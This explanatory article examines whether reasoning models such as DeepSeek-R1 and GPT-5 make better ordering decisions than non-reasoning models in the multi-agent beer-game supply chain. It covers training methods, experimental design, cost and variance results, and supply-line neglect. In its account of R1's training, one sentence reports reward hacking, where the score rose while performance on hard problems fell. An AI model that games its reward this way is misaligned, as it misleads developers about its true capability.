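# Do reasoning models make better sequential decisions than base models when several agents interact?

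## Reasoning models, base models and decisions among several agents

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Examples include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 can follow instructions and hold conversations, but they lack that training and write out intermediate steps mainly when a prompt asks for them. In both cases, the steps are called a "chain of thought".

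Developers usually report the gains from reasoning on problems with one solver and one right answer. The beer game instead tests decisions among several agents. It is a simulated supply chain that management researchers have run with human players for decades. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each decide every week how much to order from the stage above. None of them sees the others' stock, goods take weeks to arrive, and an order placed in panic at one stage becomes the next stage's demand. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, put language models in all four roles. Whether a model that reasons at length orders more sensibly than one that does not depends a good deal on which two models one compares and on what counts as sensible.

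### How a reasoning model comes about

Every language model starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network later trained into R1, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A network at this stage is called a pretrained base, and it continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the network may answer it or add another question, since web pages contain both patterns.

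Instruction tuning turns such a network into an assistant. Developers collect pairs of requests and good responses and adjust the network to make those responses more probable, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows. People compare answers, a second network (the reward model) is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is adjusted to favour answers that score well. DeepSeek-V3 is V3-Base after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

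Reasoning models get a further kind of reinforcement learning, on questions whose answers a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did it. They began with an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained directly from V3-Base with no supervised fine-tuning at all. A short template asked for the reasoning first and the answer second. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$. In mathematics the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not; for code, a set of test cases decided. (Keeping to the required format earned a reward as well.) The training algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

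$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

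Long reasoning appeared even though nobody graded the intermediate steps, because attempts in which the model checked and revised its work more often ended in right answers. During training, the responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. R1 itself therefore took a longer route:

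1. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They sampled answers from the result, kept the correct ones (about 600,000 examples), added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and the like, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
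4. They finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and brought in rewards for general helpfulness only in the last 400, because longer training against a preference model led to reward hacking: the score went up while performance on hard problems went down.

R1 and V3 both derive from V3-Base, so R1 is not V3 with reasoning added, although it reuses some of V3's fine-tuning data.

R1's reasoning questions came from mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, none of which puts the model among other agents whose moves change the problem. The supervised examples averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation, which Guo and colleagues concede may limit the model over multiple turns. They also left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. An order in week seven of the beer game is even harder to check, since the right number depends on what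 three other agents in the supply chain do. One can train on the game's own payoff instead, as Jiang and colleagues did with two conventional reinforcement-learning programs that they used as baselines. R1 learned to reason on other tasks, so any benefit in the game has to transfer from them.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested under controlled conditions how far such training transfers. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining, and then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. They measured the chance that a single attempt is right and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement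 learning improved the single-attempt score but not the best-of-128 score, which means the model had become more reliable at what it could already do. On longer problems, the best-of-128 score improved as well, provided the training questions were just beyond the model's competence, at 11 to 14 operations.

A second experiment kept the arithmetic the same but changed the story around it. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the gains from reinforcement learning did not transfer to it. At 1% they did, even on the longest problems. These are toy models, so the results can't be used to predict how GPT-5 would behave, but two points apply to games. A player submits one order per week, not 128, so greater reliability alone would be useful. Transfer also seems to require some earlier exposure to the setting, and a model trained on web text has presumably seen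 inventory management.

Researchers usually use public tests to show that the training worked, and Jiang and colleagues cite four when they classify their models as reasoning or base. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, consists of competition problems with numerical answers. GPQA contains doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. MMLU tests broad knowledge through multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench requires a model to repair faults in real software projects.

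### Three comparisons under one name

The two papers use "base" differently. Guo and colleagues use it only for V3-Base and call V3 the "instructed" model, while Jiang and colleagues call V3 and GPT-4.1 base models. A reader who misses this difference will misunderstand what the game results measure.

Comparing R1-Zero with its pretrained base, V3-Base, comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero had no other training after pretraining. But the comparison is of little use for games, because a pretrained model that does not reliably follow the instruction to put its order in brackets would play badly for reasons unrelated to judgement.

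A reasoning model can be compared with a sibling or an earlier instruction-tuned model, as R1 is with V3 and GPT-5 is with GPT-4.1 in the beer game. Both models in each pair can play, but they differ in more than one way. R1 and V3 share a pretrained base but differ in their supervised examples and final preference training, as well as in the reinforcement learning on checkable answers. How GPT-5 relates to GPT-4.1 is not known outside OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues also prompted all their agents, including V3 and GPT-4.1, for a chain of thought, so the comparison is between reasoning elicited by a prompt and reasoning instilled by training.

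A third comparison keeps the weights the same and switches reasoning on or off. This is possible with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reasons by default but does not when a request sets its effort to "none", according to T-Systems, which hosts the model. Because pretraining, data and size are the same in both conditions, the comparison isolates the value of writing out the steps when making a decision. It does not measure the value of reasoning training, since the model has had that training in both conditions and may still use some of what it learned when it gives short answers.

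These comparisons can give different results without contradicting each other. For example, R1 could beat V3 at some game while a hybrid model played equally well with its reasoning on and off. That would suggest that the improvement came from training rather than from the visible reasoning steps.

By late 2026 the leading models all reason, and users cannot turn reasoning off in several of them. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* says that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and that a request to disable it in Opus 5.5 returns an error. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models whose thinking users cannot turn off. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol supports reasoning settings from "low" to "max" but not "none". The option to turn reasoning off remains mostly on smaller or faster models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and, at the three lower effort levels,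 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-5, the OpenAI model in the beer game, apparently never had this option, since Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* says that models before GPT-5.1 do not support "none" and default to medium.

For the strongest models, the comparison is increasingly between effort settings of the same model, such as "low" and "high". These settings differ less sharply than their names suggest, because Anthropic describes effort as a signal and not a strict budget. At a low setting, Claude still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, only less. Anthropic's models also adjust the amount of thinking to each request within a setting, so an agent in a twenty-week game may reason at length in week three and hardly at all in week four. Lower effort also brings fewer and terser tool calls, which matters when an agent has to look things up before it moves. The same level does not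 mean the same amount of thinking in every model. Results for GPT-5 against GPT-4.1 are informative about those two models, but they do not show what Fable 5.2 would gain from a higher setting.

### The task, formally

The games in question share a structure that one can write down. There are $n$ agents and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything relevant to what happens next. Agent $i$ does not see the state. It sees an observation $o_t^i = O_i(s_t)$, usually a small part of it, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The actions of all the agents together, plus chance, produce the next state:

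$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$$

Here $P$ is the transition rule. Each agent also receives a payoff $r_t^i = R_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$, and its total over the game is $G_i = \sum_t r_t^i$. An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)$ gives the probability of each action given its history $h_t^i$, which consists of its observations and actions so far. The symbols $s$, $a$, $r$ and $\pi$ are standard in reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses $s$ for "a state or observation". It helps to distinguish the two when several agents interact, because much of the difficulty comes from the difference between the state and what each agent observes.

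In the beer game the state consists of the stock and unfilled orders at all four stages, together with every order and shipment still on its way. The retailer's observation is its own corner of this: the customers' demand, its stock, its backlog and the deliveries now arriving. Its action is a whole number, the size of its order. For the transition, take the retailer's stock $I_t$ in the version of Jiang and colleagues:

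$$I_t = I_{t-1} + S_{t-2} - D_t$$

$S_{t-2}$ is what the wholesaler shipped two rounds ago, and $D_t$ is this round's demand, a random whole number from 0 to 8. A negative $I_t$ is a backlog. The cost each round is 0.5 for each unit in stock and 1.0 for each unit of backlog, and the payoff is the negative of this cost. A retailer with 12 units that receives 4 and sells 8 ends the round with 8 and incurs a cost of 4.0. A retailer with 2 units that receives nothing and faces demand for 7 ends at −5 and incurs a cost of 5.0.

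The definition implies two properties that a mathematics problem lacks. First, the order $a_t^i$ does not appear in the equation for $I_t$. It affects the agent's costs some rounds later, after the order has travelled up the chain and the goods have travelled down, and by then the agent has placed several more orders. Second, from agent $i$'s point of view, the other agents' policies are part of the transition rule, so its best policy depends on theirs. For example, replacing the wholesaler with a more nervous one changes the retailer's best policy even though the rules stay the same.

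### One turn of a language-model agent

A program runs the simulation and sends the language model text only when a decision is due. The model then sends text back. Jiang and colleagues print their prompts, so readers can follow a turn from start to finish.

Before the first round, each agent receives a system message. In the ordinary condition, the agent is told that it cannot see the other stages and must decide from its local state. In the information-sharing condition, it is told that it can see stock and backlog along the whole chain and should make "globally optimal decisions". The second message therefore changes both what the agent can see and the goal it is given.

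In each round, the agent receives another message with the round number, its place in the chain, its current state, and either the newest demand figure (for the retailer) or the order from the stage below (for everyone else). Under information sharing, the message also includes the stock and backlog of all four stages. It then restates the aim of minimising cost, with the two unit costs. The agent must end its reply with its order, written as a non-negative whole number in brackets.

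The model now generates its reasoning. R1 writes it in a marked section before the answer, while V3 writes its steps as part of the answer because it was prompted to. The other agents never see this reasoning, so it affects them only through the order.

The program next searches the reply for the bracketed number and discards the rest, so a careful analysis and a lazy guess that both end in "[6]" count as the same move. A model can also fail at this step for reasons unrelated to strategy, since a reply in the wrong format yields no usable move. Guo and colleagues list structured output among R1's weak points, and they report that the model is sensitive to prompts and consistently does worse when a prompt includes worked examples. A study that gives two models the same prompt may therefore still favor one of them.

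Once the program has all four orders, it moves the goods, updates stock and backlog, charges the costs, and starts the next round from the new state.

The experimenter chooses what information the agent carries into that round, and this choice is easy to overlook. Jiang and colleagues call the round's message "the complete and sole prompt for each round". Taken literally, this means that the agent sees neither the earlier messages nor its earlier reasoning. In week eight it has its stock, its backlog and its arriving deliveries, but no record of why it ordered 10 in week five or how the wholesaler has behaved since. In the notation above, its policy depends on $o_t^i$ and not on $h_t^i$. If such an agent seems to forget goods that it ordered and that have not yet arrived, possible causes include poor reasoning and missing information in the prompt.

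Other designs send the whole conversation back every round, so whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning depends on the interface. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the interface preserves that reasoning as long as the program only adds to the conversation. If the program edits an earlier turn, for instance by inserting a status line and removing it on the next request, all the reasoning after that point becomes invalid. The request then fails or, if the developer has chosen that option, the interface drops the invalid reasoning. If the conversation passes to an older model partway through, the interface drops the newer model's reasoning, by default without notice. Two studies of the same game with the same model can therefore test rather different players, because the model may have its earlier reasoning in one study but not in the other.

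### Four meanings of "better"

Even after all this has been settled and the results are in, a study's claim that one model decided better than another may mean any of four things.

One measure of better decisions is a higher payoff for the agent itself, a larger $G_i$. This is the natural measure in a contest, and each player in the beer game is also instructed to pursue it.

"Better" can also mean a higher payoff for the group, a larger $\sum_i G_i$. In a supply chain this means a lower total cost, which does not necessarily follow from a lower cost at one stage. When Jiang and colleagues placed a single reasoning model at one of the upper three stages without information sharing, that stage's cost fell but the cost of the whole chain rose.

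Steadiness across runs is a third criterion. Language models sample their outputs at random, so the same agent in the same position may order 4 units today and 9 tomorrow. An operator may prefer a slightly worse average to an occasional disaster. Jiang and colleagues ran each configuration 32 times, which shows how much results vary across runs. They also report the variance of orders within a single game, which is a different measure because an agent's orders could swing wildly from week to week but be identical in every run.

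The fourth meaning is likeness to human behaviour, which can conflict with the others. Social scientists would like to use language models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects, so the models ought to make the same mistakes as people. Jiang and colleagues share this aim, and count it as a success that their agents reproduce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger further up the supply chain. Supply-chain managers want to eliminate this effect. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sets orders from recent demand, and counted it as a weakness that the rule produced no significant bullwhip effect.

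## Ordering stock under delay: DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in the beer game

Teachers at MIT developed the beer game to teach management students about delay and feedback. In the board version described in Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a deck of cards determines customer demand, and players pass their order slips face down. The rules take minutes to learn, and each player decides only how much to order each week, yet the teams in Sterman's experiment ran up ten times the cost of a simple ordering rule. Sterman traced much of the excess to players who forgot about beer they had ordered but not yet received. Tracking this beer takes only addition and subtraction, so a model that reasons step by step before ordering should have an advantage.

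### The rules as equations

Number the stages 1 to 4, from the retailer to the manufacturer. Let $O_t^i$ be the order that stage $i$ places in week $t$, $S_t^i$ the amount it ships to the stage below, and $I_t^i$ its inventory (negative for a backlog). The retailer's equation was given earlier. For the wholesaler and the distributor, the orders of the stage below take the place of demand, and they arrive two weeks late:

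$$I_t^i = I_{t-1}^i + S_{t-2}^{i+1} - O_{t-2}^{i-1} \qquad (i = 2, 3)$$

The manufacturer has no supplier. Its order starts a production run of three weeks:

$$I_t^4 = I_{t-1}^4 + O_{t-3}^4 - O_{t-2}^3$$

Each stage's cost over a game of 20 weeks is

$$C_i = \sum_{t=1}^{20} \left[\, 0.5 \max(I_t^i, 0) + 1.0 \max(-I_t^i, 0) \,\right]$$

and the cost of the chain is the sum over the four stages. The order travels up for two weeks and the beer travels down for two more, so an order that the retailer places in week 5 brings beer in week 9 at the earliest. If the wholesaler has run out, it takes longer.

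Jiang and colleagues made every level of demand from 0 to 8 equally likely and started each stage with 12 cases. They tested six line-ups in each model family, DeepSeek and GPT. One had four non-reasoning agents, one had four reasoning agents, and the other four each had a single reasoning agent at a different stage, with non-reasoning agents at the other three. They ran each line-up 32 times with information sharing and 32 times without, for a total of 768 games.

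The equations come from Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, but the printed versions contain mistakes that matter to anyone rebuilding the simulation. In the main text of Jiang and colleagues, the upper stages subtract their own past orders instead of those of the stage below. In both papers, the formula for shipments caps each shipment at the newest order, so beer owed from earlier weeks would never reach the customer. Jiang and colleagues also give a second inventory equation in an appendix that would prevent any stage from having a backlog. Their prompts do report backlogs to the agents, so the program presumably follows the usual rules.

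### Forgetting what is on the way

A single shop can show why forgotten orders do so much damage. Suppose its supplier never runs out, orders arrive two weeks after the shop places them, and customers buy 4 cases a week. The shop ends each ordinary week with an empty shelf and no backlog, which costs nothing. In week 1 only, customers ask for 8 cases.

Two managers react to this. Both order the usual 4 plus whatever it takes to bring inventory $I$ back to zero. The careful one also looks at $N$, the beer ordered earlier and still on its way, and subtracts anything above the normal 4:

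$$O_{\text{careful}} = 4 - I + (4 - N) \qquad\qquad O_{\text{forgetful}} = 4 - I$$

| Week | Demand | Careful: inventory | Careful: order | Forgetful: inventory | Forgetful: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |

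The managers' orders first differ in week 2. Both still have a backlog of 4, and each has 8 cases on the way that will clear it. The careful manager orders nothing extra for the backlog, while the forgetful one orders the missing beer a second time. When the surplus arrives, the forgetful manager stops ordering for two weeks, runs out, and starts again. This six-week cycle repeats without shrinking. Over twelve weeks, the careful manager pays 8 and the forgetful one pays 24.

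The supplier does even worse. Customers have bought exactly 4 cases a week since week 2, but the forgetful shop's orders swing between 0 and 8, and the supplier can't tell that customer demand is steady. If the supplier is forgetful too, its own orders swing more widely. Sterman compares the mistake to that of a restaurant guest who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because they are still hungry.

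### How people play

In Sterman's games, customers ordered 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand rose to 8 and stayed there. The 44 players whose records were clean enough to analyse responded to this single increase with orders that rose and fell in long waves. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Sterman estimated that players took account of about 34% of their supply line (the beer ordered but not yet received). Only five counted more than two thirds of it. Most players blamed customer demand for the swings, which their own orders had caused.

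Nobody had warned these players that demand would change, which gave them an excuse. Croson and Donohue removed it by telling their 44 students that demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8. They kept this on the board for all 48 weeks and paid each student according to the whole team's cost. In theory, the bullwhip effect should then vanish. The best plan is a base-stock (or order-up-to) policy, which brings inventory plus supply line back up to the same fixed total every week. A player who follows it orders exactly what the stage below has just ordered, so the swings do not grow.

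The variance of orders still rose between neighbouring stages in 82% of cases. In a second experiment with different students, everyone could see all four inventories, and the share fell to 69%. Logistics professionals who played a less formal version did about as badly as the students.

The benefit of shared information is less certain than the bullwhip effect itself. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a replication with 484 students at two universities. Median order variance was lower at both universities when players could see inventories, but the difference was statistically significant at only one.

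### Four reasoning agents against four without

In both families, teams made up entirely of reasoning models had lower costs and steadier orders than teams without any.

| Team | Information sharing | Total cost | Order variance, mean | Order variance, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 751 | 39.4 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 487 | 29.4 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 585 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
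| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 407 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 642 | 58.5 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | no | 567 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 586 | 40.4 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 412 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

R1 teams cut the chain's cost by 35% relative to V3 teams without information sharing, and by 30% with it. For the DeepSeek models, reasoning helped more than information sharing, since R1 teams that saw only their own stage did better than V3 teams that saw the whole chain. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 was only 12% without information sharing but 30% with it, because GPT-5 made good use of the extra information and GPT-4.1 gained little from it.

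Customer demand is drawn evenly from 0 to 8, so its variance is about 6.7. A stage that passed on each order unchanged would have the same variance in its own orders. In an R1 team without information sharing, the median stage's order variance is nearly twice that.

Reasoning did not reduce the amplification of orders along the supply chain. Jiang and colleagues report that order variance "increased by 82.3%" along the chain for V3 and by 79.8% for R1, and by 74.2% for GPT-4.1 and 74.3% for GPT-5. It is unclear whether these percentages are the growth in variance from one stage to the next or the share of neighbouring pairs of stages in which variance grew, which is what the similar figure of 82% in Croson and Donohue is. (There are 96 such pairs in 32 runs, and 79 of 96 is 82.3%, but none of the other three figures corresponds to a whole number of pairs.) On either reading, the reasoning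 models' orders fluctuate less in every other comparison, but the fluctuations still grow up the chain about as much as they do with the base models.

None of the paper's significance tests compares a reasoning team with its non-reasoning counterpart (R1 with V3, or GPT-5 with GPT-4.1). Most compare the same team with and without information sharing, or DeepSeek with GPT. The published means and standard deviations do allow a rough test for order variance, treating each stage in each run as one observation. Without information sharing, the gap between V3 and R1 is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is about 3.0. With sharing, the gaps are 0.7 and 4.2. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the four stages of one chain influence each other and so are not independent observations.

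No standard deviations are available for costs, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to cast doubt on the results. DeepSeek's gap of 264 would shrink to two standard errors only if the standard deviation across games were about 530, which seems unlikely when the average costs are 487 and 751. GPT's gap of 74 without information sharing is much less certain, since a standard deviation of 150 would be enough. Deviations of that size are quite possible, because Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that language-model agents' orders varied widely across repeated runs of the same beer game.

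Jiang and colleagues also conclude that their agents are much steadier than people. They compare the models' mean variances, between 29 and 58 without information sharing, with means of 8,434 and 1,148 for students at the two universities in the replication. But a few students who placed extremely large orders inflated those means, and Katok and Hyndman warn that such outliers severely distort averages. The student medians were 20 and 31. Croson and Donohue's original data had no such outliers, and there the mean was 33 and the median 17. Compared with the students in the original data, GPT-4.1 was more erratic, R1 was a little steadier, and the other two models were between those two or close to them.

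### How near to optimal?

Jiang and colleagues also claim that R1 and GPT-5 "converge on a near-optimal strategy", because the order variances of the all-reasoning teams did not differ significantly between the two model families. But two models can agree on a poor strategy, and the text and tables give neither the optimal cost nor the cost of the simple demand-tracking rule they tested.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) provides two baselines. They mainly study a port closure, but also ran the game for 40 days in normal weather, with the same demand, unit costs and starting stock. An order-up-to policy cost 593, and an ordering rule that Sterman had fitted to human players cost 1,284. The order-up-to policy is probably a sensible version, because the cheapest targets they found, 20 cases for each of the lower three stages and 14 for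 the factory, nearly match the levels of 19, 20, 20 and 14 in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017).

Half of 593 is 297, well below the costs of 407 and 412 for the best reasoning teams over 20 weeks. But halving understates the rule's cost over the first 20 weeks. With 12 cases on the shelf and 4 in every slot of the pipeline, the chain starts with about 34 cases more than the rule calls for, and the cost of working off this excess comes in the early weeks. A fair 20-week benchmark must therefore be above 297, perhaps not very far below 400. The delays may also differ, because the prompts of Jiang and colleagues give each upper stage the order from below "for this round", whereas the equations hold it back for two weeks. With shared information, "near-optimal" could be about right. Without it, costs of 487 and 567 leave more room for improvement, and one more simulation would have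 shown how much.

### Measuring neglect of the supply line

The fixed-total policy also provides a test of whether a player forgets orders. Call the total $Z$. The policy orders $O_t = Z - I_t - N_t$, where $N_t$ is the supply line before the new order. This week's inventory equals last week's, plus the shipment that has just come in ($S_t$), minus the order from below that has just gone out ($R_t$). Substituting this gives

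$$O_t = Z - I_{t-1} - S_t + R_t - N_t$$

To see how closely a real player follows the policy, researchers fit a regression to that player's orders:

$$O_t = a_0 + a_I I_{t-1} + a_R R_t + a_S S_t + a_N N_t + a_t t + \varepsilon_t$$

The term $a_t t$ absorbs any drift over time, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unexplained remainder. A perfect player would have $a_I = a_S = a_N = -1$ and $a_R = +1$. The coefficients that matter most here are $a_I$, for beer on the shelf, and $a_N$, for beer on the way. They should be equal because a case in either place should reduce the next order by one case. If $a_N$ is closer to zero than $a_I$ ($a_N > a_I$), the player gives less weight to beer on the way than to beer on the shelf.

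Croson and Donohue's students had average coefficients of $a_I = -0.24$ for inventory and $a_N = -0.03$ for the supply line. One extra case in stock lowered their next order by about a quarter of a case, while one extra case on the way hardly changed it. All 44 students responded less to the supply line than to inventory ($a_N > a_I$). Letting participants see every inventory made almost no difference, as 42 of 44 still responded less to the supply line.

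Jiang and colleagues ran the regression on their agents and found $a_N > a_I$ in every line-up, in both families, with and without information sharing, always at $p < 0.001$. The demand-tracking rule, whose formula subtracts incoming shipments, showed no sign of neglecting them, so the method does distinguish between different kinds of players. On this evidence, R1 and GPT-5 make the same mistake as people.

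The result doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 make this mistake less often or less badly than V3 and GPT-4.1. The paper prints only p-values for these regressions, not the coefficients. The underlying sign test counts how many of the 128 agents in a line-up (four in each of 32 runs) have $a_N > a_I$, and about 83 are enough for $p < 0.001$. The table would therefore show the same entry for a line-up in which every agent forgets nearly all its orders and one in which a third of the agents forget nothing. The individual estimates must also be unreliable, because each regression fits six coefficients to at most 20 weeks of play. In addition, −1 is the right answer only when the other stages play sensibly. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* points out that nobody knows the optimal policy for a player whose partners do not follow a base-stock policy.

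Besides omitting the record of earlier weeks, the prompt lists "arriving deliveries" but not orders that the supplier has yet to fill, which are also part of the supply line. The printed prompts also do not state how demand is distributed, although the hypothesis under test is that the bullwhip effect disappears when players know this. An agent that sees only a demand of 8 cannot tell that the average is 4. Human players had their own record sheets, or the distribution on the board.

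Joo and colleagues gave their agents all of this: the distribution, the size of the supply line, and a line of history for every past day. They also set the cost of the whole chain as the goal, and never mentioned the beer game by name. Four models from 2026 played at low reasoning effort, each in a team where every agent ran the same model. In normal weather none of them produced a bullwhip effect, and orders at every stage varied less than customer demand. In a regression over all the runs, including those with typhoon warnings, GPT-6.1 Terra gave its supply line 69% to 90% of the weight it gave its inventory, Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 52% to 84%, and GPT-6.2 Sol 47% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much worse, giving it 27% at most, and at two stages it ordered more when more was already on the way.

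Sonnet's chain was also the most expensive, at 1,051 in normal weather, against 852 for Opus, 686 for Sol and 618 for Terra, which came within 4% of the order-up-to policy. The amount of reasoning does not explain this ranking. Opus and Terra both reasoned before most replies, averaging 146 and 51 tokens, but finished third and first. So language models do not always neglect the supply line, and some nearly avoid doing so when they are shown its size. These models are newer than R1 and GPT-5, though, so better information may be only part of the reason.

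Even models that keep track of their stock can order erratically. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, put three small reasoning models into a similar four-company chain, in which unfilled orders are lost and each company is scored on its own assets. The models' explanations suggest that they kept track of goods in transit, but all three amplified demand, by 7 to 25 times at the retailer and by 13 to 179 times at the top of the chain. This was largely because they ordered nothing for a week or two and then a large batch, although there was no fixed charge per order to make this worthwhile. Without a disruption, a rule that repeated each incoming order hardly amplified demand at all. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, also found significant ordering biases in most of the language models they tested.

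### One reasoning agent in a team of four

Jiang and colleagues found that, without information sharing, a lone reasoning agent above the retailer cut costs at its own stage but raised the whole chain's costs and order variance compared with a team with no reasoning agent. A lone reasoning agent helped the chain only when it was the retailer, and then only somewhat. When the agents could see the whole chain, the harm disappeared, although a team of four reasoning agents remained the cheapest. The paper shows these costs in charts and does not test the differences statistically.

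The authors give a two-part explanation. The agents are short-sighted, as the regression indicates, and better reasoning "amplifies, rather than corrects" their overreaction to the distorted orders they receive. The agents are also self-interested, and cut their own costs at the expense of the others.

Short-sightedness alone does not explain the other results well. Four reasoning agents had the lowest costs and the steadiest orders, even without information sharing. If reasoning made overreaction worse, they should have done more damage than a single reasoning agent. The explanation could still hold if reasoning agents overreact only to erratic partners. Comparing the lone reasoning agent's coefficients with those of the agent it replaced would help settle this, but the paper does not give them.

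A self-interested wholesaler will hold less stock than is best for the chain, because its own costs don't include those its shortages cause the retailer. If the wholesaler is one case short for a week, it pays 1.0 for the backlog. The retailer, who was counting on that case, may then be short as well and pay another 1.0. The better the wholesaler is at optimising, the closer its stock will be to the level that minimises its own costs rather than the chain's. A retailer has no stage below it to harm, which would explain why a reasoning agent does no damage in that role.

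Calling this a bias of the models is misleading, though. Jiang and colleagues define each agent's task as minimising its own cost, and the prompt for blind agents asks them to "minimize the cost" right after describing their own stage. An R1 agent that lowers its own cost while raising the chain's has followed its instructions. Jiang and colleagues compare it with Croson and Donohue's students, but those students earned a bonus based on the team's total cost. Information sharing changes the agents' goal as well as what they can see, and either change could explain why the harm disappears.

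An older experiment helps separate the effect of an agent's goal from the effect of its information. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* placed one learning agent, a small neural network trained to predict the cost of each possible order, among three simulated players who followed Sterman's formula for human ordering. The network had information only about its own stage, but its training signal combined its own cost with that of the whole chain. When all four players followed the formula, the chain cost 45.1 per period. Replacing the retailer with the network reduced this to 35.1, replacing the wholesaler to 25.7, the distributor to 18.3, and the manufacturer to 6.6. A single good player with no information about the other stages can therefore help the chain from any position. In this experiment it helped most as manufacturer, the position where the reasoning agents did harm. When the chain's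 total cost carried too little weight in training, the network learned to minimise its own cost instead.

The two experiments differ in ways that favour the network. It practised for up to 60,000 games with the same partners, whereas R1 and GPT-5 had no practice with theirs. In the version with these costs, only the retailer paid for backlogs, which makes it easier for a wholesaler or manufacturer to be generous. An untrained base-stock player in the same seat also lowered the chain's cost, to between 31.5 and 36.5 depending on the position. This suggests that one player can order competently without making the others worse off, even when it takes no account of them.

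This suggests that the goal is the likelier cause of the trouble, but doesn't prove it, because the partners in the older experiment were formulas, not language models. A direct test would keep the teams mixed and the agents blind, and change only one sentence of the prompt so that each agent has to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Joo and colleagues gave blind agents that goal and saw no bullwhip under normal conditions, but each of their teams consisted of four copies of one model, so the question is still open for mixed teams.

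## How stable the decisions are from run to run

The beer-game costs reported so far are averages over many games. A company that lets a language model place its orders goes through each year only once, so it also needs to know how far a single game can differ from the average. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, a team from Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech put the same model in all four roles of the beer game and repeated each game 30 times with the same prompts and rules. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same conditions.

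### A lower average with a wide spread

In 20-week games, teams of GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, had an average cost of 7,093. GPT-5 mini teams averaged 2,142, which is 70% less than GPT-4o mini and 33% less than the student average of 3,207. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues offer a reason in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article on the same simulation. The newer models often followed an order-up-to policy, while the older ones often gave no coherent rationale for their orders.

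One model did better still, at 728, but it is unclear which one. The paper's text identifies it as Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, while the results table lists it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without reasoning training. If the table is right, the cheapest chain in the study had no reasoning model in it.

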